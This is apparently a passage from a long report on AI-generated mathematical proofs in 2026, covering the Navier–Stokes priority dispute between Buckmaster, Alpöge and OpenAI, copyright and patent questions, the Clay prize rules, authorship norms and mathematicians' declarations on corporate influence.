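Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is the pressure. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are the effects of pressure, viscosity (measured by ν) and an outside force f. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

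Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call blowup. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B are that blowup never happens without an outside force, A for infinite space and B for space that repeats at regular intervals in every direction. Statements C and D are that blowup can happen in those two settings under a smooth force. The force has to be smooth because otherwise one could build the infinity into the force itself.

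Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to construct blowups. As Tao (2026) explained on the social network Mathstodon, they add small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies each ripple exponentially until it takes over and they can add the next. The force in their earlier work was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge set out to make it smooth, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says they managed this for the Euler equations on 15 August 2026 and had a Lean check a week later. He says they then began turning the AI's proof into something people could read.

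OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. They gave the four Navier–Stokes statements to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which persuaded the staff to move agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of statements C and D. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

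Buckmaster had written to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing rumours about his own work. Three days later, he spoke to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and a colleague. He asked whether the model had been trained on or had access to his Codex sessions, which contained all the project's drafts. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

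They also discussed who should write up the result. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to present OpenAI's proof in a paper without Alpöge. Scientific American reports that when he threatened to go public, he was allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has said he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof.

Buckmaster posted the Euler result and his account of these conversations just before midnight in New York on 7 September. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

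In Scientific American's summary, Buckmaster charged that OpenAI heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method to solve the full problem. Buckmaster himself was more cautious, writing that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. At first it also said that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. But on 9 September it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI later added this statement to its own report.

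### Evidence and missing records

The timing supports Buckmaster, since OpenAI says it began work because of a rumour it later traced to him and Alpöge. The methods overlap too. Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means but had used a method similar to the pair's for their Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else trying to reach the Clay problem through a smooth force.

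OpenAI has reasonable answers. Statements C and D are in the official description, so OpenAI's staff needed no tip to try them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper cites this earlier work. Alpöge and Buckmaster also did not yet have a proof of the full Navier–Stokes result for anyone to copy.

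The denial about the prompts, however, covers only the two months from early July. That period includes the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had used Codex throughout a project that had lasted most of a year. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although Alpöge worked on the project too. Earlier drafts could have revealed which approach the pair were trying, but that approach was already in print. If the denial is true, the most OpenAI could have learned from Buckmaster's older prompts is that two capable mathematicians thought the approach promising.

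Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying that OpenAI copied the pair's private research. This is fair, but nearly all the evidence comes from the two parties. An independent examiner could check most of it using records that should still exist:

- The training data for the internal model would show whether it included text from the pair's drafts, with or without their names.
- The messages in which OpenAI's staff passed on the rumour would show whether they knew only that somebody had solved a problem, or also how.
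- The agents' 2.7 million messages, with the prompts and the summaries that staff fed back to them, would show where the smooth-force method first appeared and what the agents had just read.
- The pair's dated drafts, Codex logs and Lean files would show what they knew at each stage.

Showing that none of OpenAI's records contain the drafts would clear the company of using them. But even if the drafts were in the training data, it would be hard to prove that they had helped, because nobody can trace one step of a proof to one document among billions. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. No outsider is known to have examined the other records.

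### The November result

On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, and it also answers Clay's question, because a force of zero is smooth. They and Matei Coiculescu released a similar proof for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed the day's three results by how well people had digested them, with Euler first and Riemann last. He called the Euler proof human-readable and noted that AI had contributed heavily to it.

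| Blowup result | First announced by | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu later released a readable proof | 8 September and 20 November |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

The November results show that the pair could take the subject further than OpenAI had in September, but they don't show where OpenAI got its method.

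The two sides agree about more of the credit than the headlines suggested. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the first line of the table. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea, and believes Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. In June, before the dispute, Bubeck told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that he solved problems as part of a broader programme, whereas the models had no broader agendas; in this case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied the programme.

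Although OpenAI emphasized how much its agents had done, people at the company chose the problems, moved agents from one to another and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) describes them as mathematicians who coordinated the work without contributing as experts on fluids. OpenAI's representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, so few others could have run such an experiment.

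### Researchers overtaken by AI

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had no dispute with anyone over who proved a result first. In 2016 he proved a theorem about games in which two players cannot talk to each other. In one such game, each player receives a random 0 or 1 and replies with a 0 or 1. Their replies must match, unless both received a 1, in which case they must differ. By always replying 0, they win three times out of four. If they play two of these games at once and always reply 0, they win both with probability 9/16, or about 56%. They can raise this to 62.5% if each player looks at both numbers received and chooses the two replies together.

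Ran Raz showed in the 1990s that the chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows. Yuen spent years of graduate school trying to prove the same for players who share entangled quantum particles. He could prove only that the chance falls polynomially, which is slower, and he always meant to come back to the problem. OpenAI's model proved the exponential version in a batch of results released around the beginning of August, two months before the 722 manuscripts.

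In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes complicated feelings about the proof. He was in awe, and gratified that it began where his own paper had stopped. A month earlier he had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. But the manuscript explained routine material at length and then introduced its main new idea in Section 4 as if it were obvious. If a person had written it, he would have wondered what they were hiding. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon without learning why anyone would try that approach.

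Yuen kept the credit for his theorem but lost the chance to finish a problem he was fond of. He asks what he will do when AI has solved the handful of favourite problems he has thought about for 15 years. He says he would not trade the struggle of his student days for anything, an experience that a citation can't give the next student.

After the October release, many mathematicians complained on social media that OpenAI had beaten them to results, according to 王. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why the company had to publish solutions to hundreds of problems at once. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it tests its models on hard problems to build tools for scientists, which does not explain why it published the solutions together.

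The September preprint on the Hodge conjecture for four-dimensional CM abelian varieties keeps its priority for that special case. But anyone who had begun extending its method to higher dimensions may now find it hard to publish the work, because OpenAI's manuscript covers all of those dimensions.

Journals could help such people. Since 2018, PLOS Biology has considered papers that confirm a competitor's finding if the authors submit them within six months. The argument for a similar rule is stronger in mathematics when the competitor is an AI model, because people may understand the second proof but not the first.

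### Copyright in a proof

Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the method. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and discoveries, and UK courts make a similar distinction. In Baker v. Selden (1879), a case about bookkeeping, the US Supreme Court said, as an example, that someone who writes a book on mathematics cannot use copyright to stop engineers from applying the methods in it.

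Someone who copies ten pages of another person's proof may therefore infringe copyright, but someone who learns the argument and writes it in their own words does not, even if they don't credit the person who discovered it. Mathematicians would call this uncredited use plagiarism, and a university could dismiss someone for it. So even if OpenAI had taken the method from Buckmaster's drafts, he could not have claimed the method under copyright. He would have had to rely on the company's promises about users' data, or on the law protecting confidential information.

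In the United States, a work must also have a human author to be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his AI system as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person had contributed to the picture. Most mathematicians who use AI, by contrast, choose the problem, suggest ideas and edit the result. In a January 2025 report covering such cases, the office concluded that people can own what they write themselves, including their changes to an AI's text and their creative arrangement of it. It also concluded that prompts alone are not enough with current tools, because the user does not control how the system expresses the answer. The report does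 not bind the courts. Jason Allen sued the office in 2024 over its refusal to register a picture for which he had written at least 624 prompts.

Alpöge owns the copyright in his four-page note on the Riemann hypothesis if he wrote it himself. He probably has no US copyright in Lean code that Claude wrote, even where the code implements his idea of combining two arguments, because copyright does not cover ideas.

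Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works with no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the usual 70 years after the author's death.

It is not clear how useful this rule is. The person who made the arrangements could be the mathematician who typed the prompt or the company that built the model. UK courts also expect an original work to reflect its author's own creative choices, and a text with no human author may fail that test. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule. Even where the rule applies, the owner does not get the usual right to be named as author, because the Act excludes computer-generated works from that right.

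### Patents

Nobody can patent a mathematical statement such as the Riemann hypothesis. Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, a discovery or mathematical method "as such" is not an invention, so it cannot be patented. US courts reach much the same result by treating mathematics as an abstract idea. In Gottschalk v. Benson (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary code to another, because the patent would in practice have covered the algorithm itself.

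A machine or industrial process that uses mathematics can sometimes be patented. In Diamond v. Diehr (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a way of curing rubber that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould. So OpenAI could not patent the theorem that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, but an engineer who built a faster chip around a new multiplication scheme might be able to patent the chip. Under Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), running the scheme on an ordinary computer would not be enough in the United States. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court moved closer to the European Patent Office's approach. A claim that includes any hardware now avoids the exclusion for mathematics, but the mathematics helps to show an inventive step only if it contributes to a technical result.

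Courts in both countries have also ruled, in cases Thaler brought, that an inventor must be human. Since November 2025 the US patent office has told its examiners to treat AI as a tool and to ask whether a person conceived the invention. If an AI model designed the new scheme and the chip without human help, there might be nobody who could apply for a patent.

### A Lean file built on Mathlib

Suppose a number theorist asks Claude for a Lean proof of a new lemma. The file has 300 lines and starts with "import Mathlib". It uses forty of the library's theorems by name, and Claude has copied and adapted a twenty-line proof from one of the library's files. The number theorist adds comments and rearranges the argument so that people can follow it. Different rules then apply to different parts of the file:

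| Part of the file | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The lemma and the method of proof | Nobody owns them | Nobody owns them |
| The lines that Claude wrote | Probably no copyright | Perhaps 50 years of copyright for whoever made the arrangements |
| The number theorist's comments and creative arrangement | The number theorist's | The number theorist's |
| The adapted passage from Mathlib | The original contributors', under their licence | The original contributors', under their licence |

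Lean and Mathlib both use the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they have changed. Mathlib's files normally begin with a copyright notice that names the authors, so the number theorist should keep that notice with the adapted passage.

Using forty of the library's theorems by name creates no such duty, because under the licence a work is not derived from the library if it merely links to it or refers to its contents by name. The number theorist could sell the file without publishing it. But if the download included a copy of Mathlib, as Alpöge's Riemann files did, the licence's conditions would apply to that copy.

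The number theorist could also release the whole file under the Apache License, as contributors to Mathlib must. The licence would have little effect in the United States on the lines that Claude wrote, because nobody owns a copyright in them there. But it would give people in the UK permission to copy the file, and it includes a promise not to enforce any patents that the contributed code would infringe.

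AI companies' terms often assign the user whatever rights the company has in an answer. This can settle which of them holds any rights, but it cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognize. A company that wants to control a theorem has little choice but to keep it secret.

### The Clay prize

The current rules for the million-dollar prizes date from September 2018 and do not mention AI. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute will consider a solution only once it has met these conditions:

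- A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute has published it, unless the institute has relaxed this rule on expert advice.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.
- It answers the question in the official description of the problem.

The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution. It can still award nothing. If a journal published the Riemann proof in January 2027, Alpöge could not receive the prize before January 2029.

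The rules work badly for a proof that nobody has read. No journal could referee 17 million lines of Lean by the usual methods, and the institute refuses to consider supplementary material sent by an author. The first publication to qualify might therefore be a readable account by someone else, such as Jack Thorne, who lectured on the proof in Cambridge. Alpöge could still receive a share, because the institute can split a prize with someone whose earlier published insights were crucial to the solution. But it would have to decide whether the solver was the person who found the proof or the person who explained it.

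A prize can go to "one person" or to "multiple solvers" or their heirs. The rules don't define "person". Lawyers often use the word for companies too, but companies don't have heirs. An AI model is not a person in either sense. The rules don't prevent a human from winning with an AI model's help.

OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. This hardly affects the institute's decision, because the institute chooses recipients itself and doesn't accept applications. It could consider the pair's November proof if that qualifies, or divide the prize. In September theHigherGeometer suggested that the prize might go to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since their programme led to the success and an AI could not receive it. The rule on earlier work mentions including that work's author in an award, which seems to require another recipient. According to Daily Baltic, Perelman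 refused his prize partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose ideas he had used.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's public statements have emphasized understanding more than its rules do. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and expressed hope that studying the proof would bring new human understanding. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but predicted a hard journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The institute conceded that its rules come from a time when computer checking was less developed, but said that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

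The rules require a proof to be accepted but do not mention understanding. The Riemann proof was accepted on the basis of the Lean check rather than understanding. The institute has sole authority to interpret its rules and can require both acceptance and understanding. It has not yet said whether the person who used an AI model should get all the money.

### Signing, correcting and citing

Most journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors. It has said since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. STOC has the same rule. A paper still needs a named author, and OpenAI signed its Navier–Stokes paper as a company, while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams put their names on the 3SUM paper, which presents an algorithm that Claude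 discovered. The European Mathematical Society says mathematicians have not yet resolved questions of authorship and credit for such work.

The 3SUM paper is the better model. Its two authors had worked through the algorithm and strengthened it, so a reader who finds a problem can ask them about it. A company can also correct mistakes, as OpenAI did in October, but when it signs alone, a reader may not know who can explain a step. A person's signature is no better if that person does not understand the proof. Lean can verify the steps of a formal proof, but someone still has to take responsibility for the choice of statement, the explanation and the references.

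Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically and don't say who did what, which makes it hard to credit AI accurately. Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof is an exception, because he separates his own ideas from Claude's. Readers would learn more from a short statement of this kind in every paper than from a longer list of authors.

References are harder, because mathematicians have traditionally cited the work that influenced them. According to a criticism quoted by a reader on Slashdot, OpenAI's paper on unit distances did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. If a person had left them out, colleagues would assume that the person had reached the same ideas independently, but they cannot assume this about a model trained on much of the published literature. In June, Johnson also found mathematicians complaining that AI often gives no credit for the sources of its ideas.

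The people who release an AI proof could instead cite the closest earlier work, whether or not they can show that the model used it. They would have to search the literature, which AI can help with, and ask specialists what the search missed. Software can already list every Mathlib theorem that a Lean proof uses, and notices in the library's files name the people who wrote them. Under this rule, OpenAI's manuscript on charged particles would have cited Cheverry and Ibrahim.

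## Who steers mathematics when companies hold the strongest models

Ana Caraiani worries that AI companies will gain influence over research institutions and widen inequality among researchers. The October release gave her some grounds for this, because OpenAI had run about 4,000 problems on a model that nobody outside the company could use, and then decided what to publish and when. By then, thousands of mathematicians had signed two collective protests, and an independent group of nine was advising the company.

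### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met in Leiden in the Netherlands to discuss the mechanization of mathematical research. A working group of sixteen, among them Michael Harris and Bartosz Naskręcki, spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They published it on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the declaration's *Signatories* page later gave a total of 4,443.

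The working group says AI companies are so interested in mathematics because a program can check a formal proof without human help. A company can therefore generate and check as many problems as it likes and use the results to train its models. It hopes this training will also improve their reasoning about other subjects. Mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy, but no comparable role in these companies' decisions.

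Company control of the strongest models could affect which questions mathematicians study. A kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a new definition is a good one, and David Bessis thinks a pair of definitions was his best work. Scientific American reported the concern that companies may prefer questions that show off their models, even if the answers have little impact within mathematics. The working group fears that employers and funders will start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. A young researcher might then benefit more from working on a problem that suits AI than on an important one.

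Most of the group's recommendations are for mathematicians and their institutions. It wants authors to disclose the tools and computing resources behind each paper, and to consider non-proprietary tools even if these delay the result. It asks professional societies and funders to support laboratories independent of industry, and to give researchers legal help when they deal with companies. It also wants governments to pay for public computing. Mathematicians who collaborate with companies, the group says, should keep to the standards they expect of colleagues and be free to speak openly about corporate policies.

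In *The Leiden Declaration*, a post in a professor's newsletter, Bachman agrees with most of the declaration's values but complains that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to serve those values. The demand that results appear in peer-reviewed venues may be an example. Peer review is part of the culture, and the value behind it is that other people can verify a result. Volunteers verified the Riemann proof with their proof checkers in a day, which no journal could have done.

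### The Fields medallists and AGMAI

The 25 Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026. Tao said they had written it in about a week and regretted not consulting more people, but thought the matter too urgent to wait.

The medallists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing "true/false" answers could destroy fertile ground. They add that an adviser often suggests a problem because working on it will develop a student's skills, so a student who gets the answer from AI misses that practice. They propose no specific rules, but they want mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently. They say the outcome depends largely on the people who control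 the technology.

Quanta Magazine reported that more than 7,400 researchers endorsed the declaration within days, more than had signed the Leiden Declaration in over three months. Terence Tao signed both. He had worked with Google DeepMind and organized a workshop that OpenAI paid for. He did not regret this, but he wrote in September that "the situation has deteriorated markedly".

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its nine members include Tim Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Ravi Vakil and Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration. Another member, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote the International Mathematical Union's endorsement of the Leiden Declaration.

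AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that its nine members receive no money, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, and are the only participants in its discussions. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support. These are good safeguards, but OpenAI set the group's first task, which was to advise on releasing a large number of results the company already had.

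The group published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use, the practice that had made the advice necessary. The remaining recommendations draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. A "clear plurality" of respondents, which may mean less than half, supported them, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply.

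The three texts differ more in their practical demands than in their values:

| | Leiden Declaration, 2 June | Medallists' declaration, 11 September | AGMAI, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every paper should list its tools and computing resources | No specific request | Companies should publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result |
| Access to models | Public computing and laboratories independent of industry | No specific request | Companies should stop testing advanced problems on models that others cannot use |
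| Timing of release | Press releases and blog posts must not replace peer review | Objects to rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up | Companies should publish without waiting for people to check everything |
| Citation | Authors should search for the sources of an idea, and say so if they cannot credit them | Warns of plagiarism and missing references | Upholds the norm that authors take full responsibility for a paper |
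| Support for human work | Funding, legal help and control over the use of papers as training data | Asks for urgent attention to students and the passing on of ideas | Human understanding should be part of responsible publication |

The medallists and AGMAI were dealing with different situations, so their views on timing do not necessarily conflict. The medallists did not want companies to race to announce solutions. OpenAI already had the solutions by the time AGMAI wrote its advice, and every week of delay meant that people might be working on problems the company had solved.

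### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after AGMAI published its recommendations. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted the group and "drawn on" its advice. The company adopted procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts, and published the manuscripts before people had checked them all.

OpenAI only partly followed AGMAI's advice on disclosure. Constantin reports that the group had asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave the number of problems it had attempted and estimates of the computing, but Gavin Leech and his colleagues found prompts for only ten results. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a commercial site, and said it was still looking for a community-run alternative that met AGMAI's guidelines.

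The company rejected the first request, saying it must keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to build tools for scientists. This is a reason to test models on hard problems, but it does not explain why they must be problems that people are working on. First Proof, the test on new research problems, used questions that its organizers had already answered and kept secret. However, such questions are scarce, and nobody can have leaked the answer to an open problem.

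Constantin quotes AGMAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion" and warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The Association for Human Mathematics was much harsher. Its *Statements* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "total disregard" for the norms of research and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association is right that OpenAI ignored AGMAI's central request, but the company took some of AGMAI's other advice, and mathematicians such as Kevin Buzzard supported the decision to publish.

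### How large the gap is

The first round of First Proof, in February, gave AI ten statements to prove, and its results are a rough measure of the two tiers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best publicly available models could prove two. Amateurs and professionals then spent a week building systems in which several models checked one another's work, and solved one more. Google and OpenAI together solved eight, at least partially. Ten problems are a small sample, and the companies may also have used more computing power, so better models may not account for the whole gap.

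The gap can also close quickly. Around the beginning of August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, and by early October Dana Moshkovitz was using a version of Astra to read the Unique Games proof. But a company can do a lot with a two-month lead. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training its next model on 28 August. By 21 September, 24 days later, that model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

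Money is a smaller obstacle for most problems. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports that OpenAI put the total cost of the ten August results at about $2,000. Many departments could afford the average of about $200 a problem if they had the model. The Navier–Stokes effort would have cost a customer $15 million, so cheaper access would not have given everyone an equal chance at it.

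In the mathematician Matteo Capucci's summary (2026), part of AGMAI's advice is that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. This would let mathematicians choose their own problems. It would not by itself stop unread proofs from piling up, and might add to them, because thousands of people could then produce them.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made another argument for access in December. He said researchers without the tools behind a result may be unable to verify it, and gave the Riemann proof as an example, according to EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research*. That proof can be checked without Claude, but Kobeissi's point is stronger for research that builds on a proof. Someone who can ask the model why it tried a particular step will probably learn the method sooner than someone who has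 only the code.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI argues that its models give scientists new abilities, and that it shares both the tools and the results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. OpenAI also promises to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results, and says it is working to release the model behind the October manuscripts.

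These are benefits, and Caraiani herself uses a model that OpenAI offers free to researchers. But UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so 100,000 places would cover only about one in ninety. The offer applies to ChatGPT models, not to the ones OpenAI is still testing. It can reduce inequality between rich and poor universities, but it doesn't change the company's lead over all of them.

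Google DeepMind has concentrated its support on particular institutions. In October 2025 it and Google's charitable arm announced the AI for Math Initiative, which offers funding and access to tools such as AlphaProof, a system for finding formal proofs. The five partners are Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study, the Simons Institute in Berkeley, the Tata Institute in India and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. The initiative narrows the gap between their researchers and the company's, but colleagues elsewhere may fall further behind, which is the inequality Caraiani fears. The partners include her own university and the institute that hosts AGMAI, though nothing suggests that this has influenced the group's advice.

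Anthropic has offered researchers free credits for its models since May 2025, at first mainly in biology. It has also released the complete Lean code for its largest proofs. But Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that the company, too, had used an unreleased research model in the work on the Riemann hypothesis that led to its August result. AGMAI's first request therefore applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

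Companies gain influence more easily when public money is unreliable. Tao organized the OpenAI-funded workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. In the summer of 2025 the US government suspended the institute's main grant, and a court ordered the government to restore it. An institute whose main grant can be suspended has good reason to welcome a company's offer. The Leiden working group expects university budget cuts to push more researchers into partnerships in which the company has the better lawyers and most of the bargaining power.

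Shao Chengyang, in the Chinese essay *当AI巨头开始在数学中圈地，数学家必须找准前进的方向* (2026), dismisses requests for discounts and computing subsidies as mild begging. Shao wants any company that trains on public mathematics to have to publish its models' reasoning logs and the paths they searched. Such records would help readers, as OpenAI's summary of the work on charged particles did by showing that it drew on work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. But companies guard these records closely, partly because rivals could use them to train competing models. Mathematicians would need help from governments to force companies to publish them.

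### A literature without a community

Tim Gowers fears that the mathematical literature may grow without any community understanding it. In an essay published in 2000, he was already asking whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and he imagined computers taking over the routine work first and eventually the research.

Mathematicians know many things that their papers leave out, such as which lemma matters most, which published proof has a gap that everyone knows how to fix, and whom to ask. Until 2026 the literature could not get far ahead of what mathematicians understood, because they had to understand the last paper well enough to write the next. AI removes this limit because a model can use one AI-written proof in another, as OpenAI's model did for Hilbert's tenth problem, and this can continue without anyone having followed the first proof.

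The literature might then be correct but of little use to people. A physicist or engineer who needed a theorem could ask a model for it, but would have trouble finding anyone who could say whether it suited the purpose. Mathematicians would also lose some ability to judge which new questions matter. The Leiden working group considers this judgement essential, and thinks people acquire it by doing research they direct themselves.

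Someone has to want to do the work of keeping up with AI proofs. Bessis told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a casual post announcing the solution of a big problem would obviously go viral, and then asked, "What are the incentives for people to sort out the mess". Jack Thorne filled a lecture theatre by explaining the Riemann proof, so the most famous results have an audience. It is much less clear who will explain number 500 in OpenAI's repository, or why a young mathematician should spend a year on it.

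### Students and early careers

Young mathematicians protested before the medallists did. Quanta Magazine reports that in late July Kirwin Hampshire, a graduate student at the University of Victoria in Canada, called the Leiden Declaration a "well-muffled scream". A few days later Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, called for a boycott on using AI to prove new theorems. Max Weinreich, an assistant professor in New York, then argued for opposing all use of AI in mathematics. Quanta's reporter thinks a total boycott is unlikely because many mathematicians already rely on the models.

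Iris Shi, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Florida, wrote that "easy incremental progress gets spit out by the LLM" while the human author is left cleaning up its prose. This especially affects beginners, because a good thesis problem is one that nobody has solved but a student can solve within a few years, and an AI model is now likely to solve such a problem in an afternoon. Senior mathematicians already have jobs, reputations and a feel for the subject that they developed on such problems.

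Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to being first, especially when AI can produce the argument with little work. The participants want departments to credit a young mathematician's own proof or partial progress even if an AI-generated result overlaps it. They also want hiring decisions to count the work of turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics, and they want to keep ways of contributing to mathematics that do not depend on AI.

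They suggest that departments consider letting job applicants submit research statements without future plans. Such plans have long been central to an application, but a committee now has little reason to trust a five-year plan when AI might carry it out before the applicant starts work.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that some mathematicians were leaving academia for OpenAI, Google and AI start-ups. Shao expects the profession to divide into a small elite, supported for its cultural value, and a much larger group of "maths workers" with bachelor's or master's degrees. The workers would put industrial problems into formal language and run AI tools on them. This might mean more jobs for people with mathematical training but fewer opportunities to do research.

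It is too early to measure whether any of this is happening on a large scale. American universities advertise most academic posts in the autumn and fill them the following spring. Students who decided against a doctorate in the summer of 2026 would be missing from the applications due that winter and from the classes that begin in autumn 2027. Any decline will also be hard to interpret, because US research funding was already under pressure in 2025. Comparing mathematics with a subject that faces similar cuts but has fewer AI results would help separate the causes.

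### The optimists' reply

Before the summer, Tao had described a more hopeful future, which he called "big mathematics", in which large, decentralized groups of people and machines divide up a problem, with people taking the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work. OpenAI's August results reminded the programmer Simon Willison (2026) of this idea. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, has said he expects to be doing the best work of his life in five years because of these tools.

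Liam Price's proof about primitive sets is good evidence for this view, because he was an amateur using a model that anyone could pay for. Ten years earlier he would have had little chance of contributing to a sixty-year-old problem in number theory. Marcus du Sautoy's gratitude for his own answer also supports this view.

However, Price and du Sautoy chose their own problems, while in October a company chose thousands of them. Tao's vision depends on people organizing the work and having the tools to take part, which may explain why he promoted it in June and still signed the declaration in September. The optimists could be right about what a mathematician can do with AI even if AGMAI is right about who will get results first.

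A regular version of First Proof could show which effect is stronger. If organizers gave the same new problems to companies' internal models and to the public ones, they could measure the gap and see how many months it takes to close. Knowing who is proving theorems with AI would also help. The optimists would have a strong case if a growing share of the results that specialists find useful came from people outside the companies and the richest universities.

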